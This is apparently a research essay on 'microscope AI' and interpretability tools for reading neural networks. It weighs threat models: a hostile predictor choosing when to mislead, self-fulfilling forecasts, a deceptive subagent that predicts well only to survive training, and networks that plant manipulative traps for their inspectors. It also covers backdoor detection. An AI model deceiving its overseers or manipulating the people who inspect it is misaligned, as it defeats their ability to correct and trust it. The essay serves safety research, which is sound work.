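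No computer could run this predictor anyway. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print it. One can improve the estimate by running more programs for longer, but can never tell how far it is below the true value.

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a version that computers could run, which limits the length and running time of the programs, and noted that its total error has a firm upper limit. Someone else replied that a hostile program could stay within that error limit and still choose when to be wrong. The arithmetic supports this, since a predictor that is perfect a million times and then once gives the truth a probability of one in a million has an average loss of only about 0.00001. However, a limit on running time would exclude most programs that simulate whole universes. *Am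 I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another doubt, which is that the inhabitants of these universes would have to understand the predictor with less computing power than it takes to use it. Someone replied there that such gaps are common, since some algorithms are far more efficient than others at the same job.

The attack works only if someone relies on a forecast at the critical moment, and nobody does so when the model is only inspected. Inhabitants who foresaw an inspection could try to shape what the inspectors find, but the argument would then depend on one more guess in addition to the many it already needs. The argument also assumes a predictor that weighs all programs, while gradient descent adjusts one network. It is a good reason to distrust a proof of safety that assumes perfect prediction, but weak evidence about a network that somebody could train.

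### Predictions that make themselves true

A more ordinary danger is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines as one that changes its surroundings in a way that makes it more likely to come true. Abram Demski explored the problem in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, an October 2019 short story about a prediction machine.

Suppose that savers use a machine's forecast of whether their bank will fail this month. If the forecast risk is low, they leave their money where it is, and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast risk is high, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99 per cent. Forecasts of 5 per cent and 99 per cent would therefore each be correct once made. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. The average loss is about 0.20 for the first forecast and 0.06 for the second, because an outcome with a 99 per cent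 chance is more predictable than one with a 95 per cent chance. A machine that selected the correct forecast with the lowest loss would forecast 99 per cent, and the bank would almost certainly fail as a result.

A model could also arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without choosing to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators keep asking a machine the same question. Each time, the machine treats its previous answer as another fact about the world, so its answer changes. Eventually it reaches an answer that remains correct after being announced, and it keeps giving that one. It might also predict this whole process and give the final answer immediately.

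John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considered a machine whose model of the world includes an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify that predictor as the machine itself. This would make deliberate scheming less likely. The bank could still fail, though, because the machine can take the effects of a published forecast into account without identifying who made it.

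Inspection lessens this danger. When developers train a network on old records, the outcomes have already happened, so no forecast can change them. If nobody then publishes the network's forecasts, savers have nothing to react to. The problem returns if people act on what they learn from the network and developers train the next one on the results. Credit scoring already has this problem, because a bad score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely. If inspecting a network led banks to treat some trait as a sign of default, later data might seem to confirm the finding for the same reason. People would at least have time to test the finding before using it.

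### Contents that manipulate their readers

A network that is only inspected still has outputs of a kind, because researchers learn things from reading it. A commenter in the 2019 discussion warned that people might be manipulated just by looking at the learned weights of a powerful enough system. The same commenter listed stranger risks of a computer with no connections, including that a simulated mind inside it might suffer or that the system might find some far-fetched way to act through its own hardware.

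In response to this worry, Byrnes half-jokingly described an extreme precaution. Developers would bury the computer in an underground bunker and train the model under homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. When training finished, they would cut the power, dig up the computer and inspect the model. The bunker would keep the system from affecting anyone during training, but Byrnes pointed out that an ambitious system with bad aims could still leave manipulative booby traps on the hard drive for whoever dug it up.

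Gurkenglas proposed limiting the information that goes into a system as well as what comes out. A system that knows almost nothing about people can't design an attack that works especially well on them. Developers could train it on the simplest abstract game that demands general intelligence, and study it only to learn about AI design. Gurkenglas suggested Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play.

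This plan makes the model much less useful. Byrnes observed that such a system would not understand what causes Alzheimer's disease, for example, but that it might still learn quite a bit about the world by observing its own algorithm. Gurkenglas conceded that it might work out that someone was studying it, and perhaps even the laws of physics. A narrower model seems a better compromise for most purposes. A network trained only on measurements of cells could teach biologists a great deal but would have little data from which to learn how biologists think.

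If researchers read only the weights, a booby trap in the network can't adapt to them. If they also feed the network inputs, a capable network might respond to signs that somebody is studying it. In both cases, a trap requires something in the network to have modelled its future readers and had a reason to influence them, and training on old data rewards neither. Inspection alone therefore doesn't remove the danger, but the danger depends on whether a predictor could contain something with aims that reach outside the computer.

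### Whether a subagent would look outside

Cohen and Hutter give the fullest argument that a predictive model would not gain total control over humanity. They discuss imitation learners, which are networks trained to predict what a person would do next. Part of their argument is that no human has ever gained such control, so a network that did would be a very poor imitation of one. This part doesn't apply to a model of the weather, which isn't trained to imitate people.

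Cohen and Hutter's reply to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applies more widely. Yudkowsky argues that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention. In his view, something inside the network must make those decisions to predict accurately, and the surest way to reach almost any goal would be to take control of the world first. Cohen and Hutter call this decision-maker a subagent and ask what it would believe about its own choices.

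Two beliefs would fit everything the subagent has experienced. In the simpler one, its choices affect the current calculation, and nothing after the prediction matters. In the other, its choices alter a computer on Earth and, through that computer, everything else. The subagent may know a lot about Earth in either case, since it helps to predict people who live there. But the second belief also requires an account of how the subagent's choices affect Earth, and the subagent has never observed such an effect. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect it to hold the first belief and to have no reason to try to affect the outside world.

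One could object that a good enough model of Earth already includes the computer, so making the connection takes no extra work. They answer that such a model includes only the choices the computer actually makes. To compare its options, the subagent must also know what would follow from the choices it rejects. It would have to change the state of one particular machine in its model of Earth and work out the results. Real hardware can also affect its surroundings in unintended ways, but engineers work hard to prevent this, and a subagent that expects no such effect won't look for one.

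Hubinger and colleagues described a subagent that understands its situation and predicts well only to survive training and pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter object that a network containing such a subagent would also need a part that works out the correct answer. During training, the subagent would only have to let that answer through, and they write that "a rock could do that". They argue that training should therefore gradually remove the subagent or repurpose its weights, but admit that this argument is not conclusive.

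They also point out that a network can make a plan without carrying it out. A network that imitates a businesswoman may contain a procedure that plans how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and paying from a bank account. When the procedure finishes, the plan is stored in some memory cells, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails.

This reasoning makes a hostile subagent in a pure predictor look unlikely, and it supports microscope AI more directly than it supports oracles, because nothing carries out the plan when a model is only inspected. But it relies mainly on simplicity, and gradient descent does not always find the simplest solution. Training data that covers much of the world's text would also describe how developers train and inspect such models. The more complicated belief would then add less complexity than Cohen and Hutter suppose, although it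 would still not help the model make its next prediction.

### Networks that learned by acting

In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Several people in the 2019 discussion asked why such a network couldn't also serve as a microscope. It only needs to act during training, and researchers could then disconnect it and study what it had learned. Researchers have studied AlphaZero this way. Olah still thought that networks trained by reinforcement learning raise a much wider range of accident concerns than networks trained on fixed data.

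Some of those concerns arise before anyone inspects the network. It acts throughout its training, which is harmless on a simulated chessboard but much less so on the internet. Training also selects its outputs for their consequences, so Byrnes's safety feature is absent from the start. Cohen and Hutter's argument about the subagent also fails, because this network has observed the effects of its actions. If its environment included people, it may have learned how to influence them. Disconnecting the network would stop it from acting but would not remove that skill from its weights.

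Some people in AI safety think the training method matters less than it seems, because any system capable of original research must be able to pursue goals, however it was trained. One answer is that being able to pursue a goal when the context calls for it differs from having one fixed goal in every context. A model that predicts what researchers do would need only the ability. Reinforcement learning on a single reward is more likely to produce a fixed goal, so a network trained that way is a worse candidate for a microscope.

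The commenter who warned about manipulation through weights suspected that a disconnected computer might be more dangerous than an agent that openly controls machinery. People can see a weak agent's mistakes, and developers can stop at that point, but a system that only learns may show no problem until it is very capable.

### When an AI does the reading

Olah's version of the proposal allows an automated reader, which could read far more of a large network than any team of researchers could. Gurkenglas imagined a program that summarises the microscope's contents, and suggested that it examine them from a randomly chosen perspective, so that a booby trap couldn't be built to fit that perspective. Randomness helps against a trap that works from only one perspective, but not against errors that the summariser itself introduces. If developers train the summariser to write summaries that people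 like, they also bring back the problem that the separate interface avoided.

Much more changes if the reader is an AI agent that acts on what it reads. Byrnes hoped for an interface that could search chains of cause and effect for ways to bring about a desired result. A person could use this as a planning aid and refuse the plan, but an agent would combine the network's knowledge of the world with its own goal, search and actions. Even if the network is perfectly myopic, the combined system models the consequences of what it does, as any agent must. If the agent has an email account and access to a bank, it can carry out the plans it reads in the network.

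## What transparency tools read, and which of them need the model to run

A person or another AI reading a network depends on tools that turn its numbers into something recognisable. Some tools use only the weights. Others use activations, which researchers record while the model runs on chosen inputs, or the results of interventions, in which researchers change something in the middle of a forward pass and measure the effect on the output. Only the first kind meets the strict meaning of "without running it".

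Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, hypothesizing what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The usual test is to remove or alter a part and check whether the output changes as predicted. So even an explanation derived entirely from the weights may need some forward passes before there is good reason to believe it.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the activations and the directions overlap a little.

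For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if their activations are treated as a point on a plane and the features are given directions 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, at strength 1, reading along A gives 1 and reading along B or C gives −0.5. Many networks set negative values to zero, so B and C correctly read as absent. When A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. This works well if the features rarely occur together, but anyone who studies the neurons separately will find that each responds to more than one feature.

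Computations can overlap in the weights in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that fits 64 separate computations into layers 21 neurons wide, provided that at most one is active at a time. Someone reading such a layer's weights neuron by neuron would find several computations mixed together at each neuron.

### Probes

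A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model registers that a restaurant review is negative. They collect positive and negative reviews, run the model on each, and record its activations x at some layer. They then train a list of numbers w and a single number b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

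comes out near 1 for negative reviews and near 0 for positive ones. If w·x + b is 2 for a new review, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the review is negative. The model's own weights never change.

Training a probe requires labelled data and forward passes through the model, and every later reading requires another forward pass. Probes are so small that the size of the model hardly matters, and researchers can use them on any model they can run and record. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether activations revealed properties such as sentence length or the grammatical categories of words.

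A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A "fish" probe trained on such photographs might only be detecting fingers. Probes are also limited as a tool for microscope AI because somebody has to think of the property and label examples of it before training the probe, so they can't uncover properties that nobody has thought to look for.

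### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has named in advance. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one place, and train a second network to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In its basic form the second network computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), and then x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f lists how strongly each feature is present, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

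loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The left-hand term measures how badly the rewritten activation x̂ matches the original. The other term penalises using many features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If λ is 0.01, a description with an error of 0.04 and a total feature strength of 10 has a loss of 0.14. A rougher description with an error of 0.09 and a total strength of 4 has a loss of 0.13, so training pushes towards it. Some newer versions drop the penalty and fix how many features may be active.

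After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to say what they have in common. The method doesn't need labels, but it needs forward passes through the model at every stage. It has also been applied to very large models. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When its output replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as it had after 10 per cent of its training, so the autoencoder's description of the layer left out a good deal.

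Barez and colleagues list several problems with dictionaries. Some features never activate, and others are duplicates. A specific feature may take over some of the cases that belong to a general one, so that a "mammal" feature does not activate on elephants because the dictionary also has an "elephant" feature. Retraining the autoencoder from different random numbers can produce different features. Anyone who hopes to discover an unknown category in nature this way should at least check that it appears in more than one training run.

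### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the network but not how earlier features produced them. In a transformer, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. A transcoder is a stand-in for an MLP, trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

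To explain one particular prediction, researchers run the model on the prompt, note which transcoder features are active, and estimate how much each contributes to the next:

contribution of feature i to feature j = (strength of i) × (output direction of i · input direction of j)

The dot product is large when i writes in the direction that j reads. Features and their contributions together form an attribution graph. For "The soup was not good", the graph might show a path from features for "not" and praise to a feature for complaints. Anthropic has built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model whose size it has not published.

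The graph describes the stand-in, which may reach the right answer in a different way from the original block. Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders use functions of a different form from the network's own, which makes explanations based on them hard to relate to its weights. They also note that estimates of an input's effect based on small changes can be badly off. For example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change to the input has almost no effect, so the estimate will be close to zero even if removing the input would matter a lot. The graph also covers only one prompt, and another prompt with the same answer may need a different graph.

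### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a suspected cause by changing it. Researchers run the model on "The soup was not good" and store its activations. They then run it on "The soup was very good", but replace the activation at one chosen place with the one stored from the first run. If the model continues the text as though the soup were bad, the activation at that place carries the relevant information and later parts of the network use it.

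Suppose a score for complaining continuations is 4 on the "not" sentence and −2 on the "very" sentence, and patching raises the second score to 2.5. By this measure, the patch restores (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 75 per cent, of the difference between the two sentences.

Researchers may also replace the activation with zero, an average, or the activation from a random text, and the result can depend on this choice. A patched network may be in a state that no real input would produce. Another part may compensate for the one researchers removed, which makes an important part look unimportant. Still, patching and similar interventions are the main way to test whether an explanation is faithful.

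The method needs at least two inputs, plus a new forward pass for each place tested, though a common gradient-based approximation reduces the number of passes. Researchers have used it on models as large as DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It uses the model's output only as a measurement, so nobody has to believe what the model wrote.

### Labels and answers in plain language

A large dictionary has too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers often use a language model to write a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. To test the description, another model tries to predict from it alone where the feature will be active in new text. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use a simpler check in *Weights Read and Write Features*. A language model is given four texts that activate one component and one text that activates a different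 component, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed a fifth of the time.

Both checks concern only the inputs that activate a feature, not what the feature does afterwards. A description can also be too broad. For example, "text about food" fits all the strongest examples of a feature that responds only to complaints about food.

Another group of tools doesn't use a dictionary. Researchers train a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them, such as what goal the other model is pursuing. The best-known examples are LatentQA and Activation Oracles, and researchers have trained Activation Oracles for models with up to 70 billion parameters. When the activations contain nothing relevant, the trained model can still answer fluently from its own general knowledge, and these answers look like the ones based on the activations.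 Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that these tools, like every tool so far, describe what a model computes on a given input, so they can't reveal behaviour that only appears on inputs nobody has thought to try.

### Weights as words and as directions

Weights don't have this limitation, since they determine what the network would do on any input, but they are much harder to read. One approach uses the model's vocabulary. The last step of a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix U, which has one row for each token (a word or part of a word). If a neuron's output weights form a direction d, then Ud gives how much that neuron raises or lowers each token's score. A neuron whose top tokens are "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday" probably promotes days of the week. A similar multiplication with the input vocabulary suggests which tokens would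 activate a neuron.

This takes no data and no forward pass, and it needs little enough compute to use on any model whose weights are available. But it assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at its ends. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. One language model feature's strongest weight connections were to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which were unrelated to its behaviour and didn't activate it. On the prompt "The team completed all", it became active because of an earlier feature, to which it had an extremely strong connection. That connection was also visible in the weights, so reading them revealed one real link along with the misleading ones.

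Researchers have also tried to split weight matrices using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a matrix stretches its input most. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reports that this reveals some interpretable structure but can't identify mechanisms in superposition. In the example with two neurons, the method returns at most two directions, perpendicular to each other, so it can't find three features that lie 120 degrees apart. It also treats each layer separately, whereas a mechanism may span several.

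Other methods use the weights for narrower purposes. WeightWatcher, mentioned in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), computes statistics of the weight matrices that help predict how well a model will generalise, but these statistics don't reveal what the model has learned. In biology, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, copied matrices directly from a frozen cell model's attention layers, although using them required a small extra network trained on cell data.

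### Networks built for reading

An ordinary MLP is difficult to read from its weights because it contains a step, such as ReLU, that treats different inputs differently. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks without that step. A bilinear layer takes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them:

output = (w·x) × (v·x)

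Every output of the layer is then a combination of products of pairs of inputs, and a symmetric table of numbers Q can describe it completely. Linear algebra can rewrite the table in terms of its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions that don't interact:

output = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

If the layer has two inputs, with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), its output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), or x₁² − x₂². The layer therefore compares the sizes of its two inputs, which is much clearer from the eigenvectors than from w and v.

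Pearce and colleagues applied this to small classifiers of handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the most important eigenvectors were pictures of its parts, including the horizontal stroke at the top in two positions. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were sizable. In networks trained without measures against overfitting, the eigenvectors concentrated on a few stray pixels, so the overfitting was visible in the weights.

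They also trained a network on a labelling rule from a public interpretability challenge. The rule labelled a picture "true" if it resembled one particular image of a 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier researchers had recovered the rule from the challenge's own network using a combination of methods, the original data set and a hint. In the bilinear version, a single eigenvector computed the required similarity, and they found it without using any data. This is a small example of microscope AI in the strict sense, though the method didn't work on the challenge's original network.

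Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than the layers in competitive language models, which use a related design with a nonlinear step. Pearce and colleagues' language-model experiments also required running the model, because they started from features that sparse dictionary learning had found in its activations. They then used the weights to work out how input features combined into output features. One small circuit flipped the sentiment of the next word after "not".

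Another design forces most of the weights to be zero during training. The remaining weights form compact circuits, and the network keeps some of its ability to model language. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a way to explain each of the tens of thousands of remaining weights. An explanation specifies when a weight is active. Removing the weight should make predictions worse on those inputs and leave them unchanged on others. Without the second condition, "always active" would pass too easily. The test needs forward passes, even though it concerns a single number in the weight file.

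Both designs help only when developers adopt them before training. They don't make an existing model any easier to read.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to split each ordinary weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, much as sparse autoencoders split activations. The network should need only a few of these pieces on any one input. Each piece measures the incoming activation's component along a direction v, then outputs a vector in another direction u, scaled by that amount.

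The weights alone don't determine which pieces are the right ones. For example, a layer with two neurons that passes on its input unchanged can be split into a piece that copies the horizontal part of the input and a piece that copies the vertical part, or into a piece for each diagonal. Any pair of perpendicular directions works, because the pieces always add up to the same matrix. Cao and colleagues argue that activations provide the missing evidence, because they show which information is present when the network uses a piece. So parameter decomposition depends on forward passes, despite its name.

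The 2025 method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it more practical but still tested it on small, artificial models. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, then applied it to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one that responded to "Woods" made "golf" much less likely, but the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. They also found that training could put new computation into pieces the two sentences didn't need, and the decomposition would then describe something the original model never did.

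The 2026 version, which Bushnaq and colleagues call VPD, works as follows:

1. Divide each matrix into a large number of pieces. There may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so that computations in superposition can have separate pieces.
2. Run the model on ordinary text. A second network reads its activations and gives every piece an importance g, from 0 to 1, at each position in the text.
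3. Rebuild the matrices with each piece multiplied by a number between its g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from nothing to full.
4. Compare the rebuilt model's predictions with the original's. Adjust the pieces and the importance scores so that the predictions stay close, even for the most damaging multipliers that a search can find, and so that as few pieces as possible are important.

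Bushnaq and colleagues show why the test needs to search for damaging multipliers. Under a weaker test, one could invent a separate piece for every training text, which produces the right prediction on that text and counts as unimportant on all the others. Together, these pieces would match the model perfectly without revealing anything about how it works. They fail if they must also be harmless at any strength on texts where they supposedly don't matter.

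The researchers used VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left the tables of word vectors alone and worked on the remaining parameters, about 28 million. VPD produced roughly 10,000 pieces in active use, of which an average of 205 were important at each position. One pair of pieces, for example, detected "it" followed by a form of "to be". Editing a single piece by hand changed the model's emoticon predictions as intended.

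The match with the original model is good but not complete. The original has an average loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces at full strength, and between 2.84 and 3.02 when the supposedly unimportant ones are weakened at random or removed. When a search looks for damaging combinations of these pieces, the divergence between the two models' predictions rises from 0.83 after 20 steps to about 40 after 320, so some combinations matter a great deal. The researchers don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, because a search can exploit slight noise in parts that the model hardly uses, but they have no settled view of how much resistance is enough.

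In the announcement of VPD, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) narrated in May, its developers nonetheless called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models that people care about. Cao and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They tried VPD on one matrix from each of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and its results on the odd-one-out check were close to guessing. Their own method, which ties each piece to an activation feature and checks it at the output of the matrix itself, did much better on that check. Because a rival team made this comparison and tested only one matrix per model, it doesn't rule out VPD working at that size, but someone still has to demonstrate that it does.

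Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens of text. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together and recovered much of a known circuit that predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. As of September 2026, researchers had applied parameter decomposition to a whole model of about 124 million parameters and to individual matrices of a model with 8 billion.

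### A language model that reads weights

Kabra and colleagues don't run the target model. They convert the rows of its weight matrices into a form that a language model with 3 billion parameters can take as input, and train that language model to answer questions about them. The only skill it had to learn first was multiplying a row of weights by an input. They trained it on thousands of different small transformers so that it couldn't memorise any of them.

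When the reader had to work through a whole MLP in one step, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent because it had found a shortcut. These transformers add the MLP's input to its output, so the reader could guess the answer 45 per cent of the time from that input alone, without looking at the weights. Splitting the job into five steps, with ordinary code doing the parts that involve no weights, raised the accuracy to 99 per cent on new targets.

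That result is impressive, but it avoids running the target only in a technical sense. The reader receives an input and calculates what the target would compute from it, which amounts to a slow forward pass on different hardware. If the target contained a search, simulating it would carry out the search.

The second half of Kabra and colleagues' work uses the weights alone. Their reader answers questions such as whether a model has neurons that never activate. Its training included harmless oddities but no backdoors, yet it could pick out models with hidden backdoors fairly well. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the simplest kind, it also flagged a fifth of the clean models. This approach is of interest because some backdoors are cryptographic and no efficient testing will trigger them. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the reader detects statistical side effects of backdoors,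 not the mechanism. The models it examined had about 2,000 parameters, and they expect that feeding in whole weight matrices would take too much computation beyond a few million.

### Addition modulo 113

The best-known network that people have fully reverse-engineered does only one kind of sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to get the rest right too.

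It did so by turning numbers into angles. Put the numbers at equal distances around a circle, so that number a has the angle 2πa/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past 112 brings one back to the start, as the task requires. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with the rule from school trigonometry, where w stands for 2π/113 or a whole multiple of it:

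cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching rule gives the sine. The final step scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

You can check this by hand with modulus 7. For 3 + 5, the score is cos(2π(8 − c)/7), which is 1 at the correct answer, c = 1, and about 0.62 at its neighbours, c = 0 and c = 2. If all the angles are doubled, the score at c = 1 is still 1, but the neighbours' scores fall to −0.22. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.40 for the runners-up. The extra multiples, or frequencies, are much more useful with modulus 113, because a neighbour's score at the lowest frequency would be 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

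They read the two ends of this algorithm from the weights. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, showed that the table of number representations consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies. The weights that lead from the neurons to the answers contained the same frequencies. They needed activations for the middle of the network, so they ran it on all the pairs and found that most neurons were close to simple combinations of cosines and sines at a single frequency. Finally, they tested the importance of these frequencies by intervening on the network, which performed as well as before when they removed everything else but failed when they removed the frequencies themselves.

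Even in this tiny network, with a known task and a complete list of possible inputs, the weights supplied only part of the explanation. The researchers also had to recognise the waves in the table, which someone who had never heard of Fourier transforms could have missed.

The explanation doesn't hold for every network that learns the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the Clock and found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could produce another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. In the example with modulus 7, the average of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, 0.62 of the way from the centre to the edge. The direction is enough to work out the answer, but the correct answer scores lower when the average is closer to the centre. It scores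 1 for 4 + 4, about 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums have the same remainder. A Clock network would score them equally. Other networks ran several methods side by side or used more complicated ones.

The Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers on circles. A researcher who inspected only the number representations in the weights would see the same waves in both and might well mistake a Pizza network for a Clock. Comparing the network's scores on different pairs of numbers distinguishes the two, but this requires running the network.

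### How far each meaning holds

| Tool | Input | Needs forward passes? | Output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Yes | Whether a chosen property is readable | Finds information that the network doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a lot of text | Yes | A dictionary of features | Missing, duplicate or unstable features |
| Transcoder and attribution graph | Activations before and after a block | Yes | A graph of causes for one prompt | The stand-in may compute differently |
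| Activation patching | Interventions during a run | Yes, often many | The effect of one part on the output | Unnatural states; other parts compensate |
| Automated labelling | Texts that activate a feature | Yes | A short description | Descriptions that are too broad |
| Questioning activations | Activations and a question | Yes | An answer in plain language | Plausible answers from the reader's own knowledge |
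| Reading in vocabulary space | Weights | No | Words tied to a direction | Misleading in the middle of the network |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | Weights, plus learned features for language models | No for small image models; yes for the learned features | Patterns that drive each output | Doesn't work on ordinary MLPs |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights and activations | Yes | Pieces of weight matrices | "Unimportant" pieces can matter in combination |
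| Weight-reading language model | Weights | No, unless it simulates the target | Answers about unusual weights | Only tiny targets; many false alarms |

Under the strict meaning, researchers today can recover the workings of a small image classifier designed to be readable, spot some irregularities in networks of 2,000 parameters, and get suggestive lists of words from the weights of a large language model. Nobody has extracted a substantial body of knowledge from a large model this way. This is partly because the tools are young and partly because the same matrix can have many valid descriptions, as the layer that passes on its input shows. Choosing among them requires knowing which inputs occur. A researcher could learn this from the training data instead of the model, but using that data to work out what the later layers receive is itself a forward pass.

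A compromise is to run the model once on ordinary text to learn a dictionary of features, and then read the connections between features from the weights. Pearce and colleagues did this with their "not" circuit, and *Circuit Insights* does something similar. This approach reduces the number of runs but doesn't eliminate them.

The loose meaning fits the tools much better. Every tool in the table is compatible with it, and several work on commercial language models. But the model still runs a great deal. A single decomposition by Cao and colleagues involved 2 billion tokens, and patching and VPD also run altered versions of the network that its developers never trained. Developers who chose microscope AI because they were afraid to run a model would have to run it on a large scale before they understood it, with its outputs used only for measurements.

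## Experiments that looked for search and planning inside predictive models

Researchers have used these tools, nearly always on running networks, to find out whether trained networks optimise internally. They usually pick a task on which optimisation would help and look for traces of it. A network that does the task well may rely only on stored associations or a fixed heuristic, it may look a few steps ahead, or it may run a general search that compares options by how well they serve a goal and could be used for other goals. The training method also matters, because a planner that emerged from pure prediction counts against the first step of microscope AI more directly than one that emerged from reinforcement learning.

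### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, a model can supply the French without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the forward pass itself performs gradient descent on a small temporary model that exists only in the activations.

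In the simplest case each example is a pair of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the temporary model is a single number W that predicts y as W times x. Its loss is

L(W) = ½ Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If W starts at 0, the slope of this loss is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of size η moves W to η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

prediction = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and η is 0.2. The slope is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so the step takes W from 0 to 2. The prediction is then 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct if the rule is to double the input.

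A linear attention layer gets the same number without ever working out W. It multiplies the query by each example's x to see how well they match, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each match by that example's y, giving 6 and 24, and adds them up to get 30. If its output weights scale the sum by 0.2, the result is 6. The two calculations agree for any set of examples, including those where each x is a long list of numbers. (The 2022 paper averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only changes the scale of η.)

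The step size was a lucky choice. With η at 0.1, one step would give a prediction of 3, and steps in the next two layers would improve it to 4.5 and then 5.25.

A layer can imitate gradient descent, but training might produce something else. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression problems. Each problem had ten examples that followed a new random rule, and the training program scored only the answer to the query. This trained the network to learn from examples, which is not quite the same as training it to predict text. The trained layer did as well as one gradient step with the best step size. It also matched gradient descent on inputs from a wider range than it had seen in training, though both did badly there.

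In the most direct test, the researchers corrected for a difference in scale, averaged the trained weights with the ones they had built by hand, and found that the resulting network had the same loss. Averaging two networks that use different methods would normally produce one that performs badly. This is one of the few cases in which someone could recognise the algorithm "without running it" in the strict sense, provided they knew in advance what the weights should look like.

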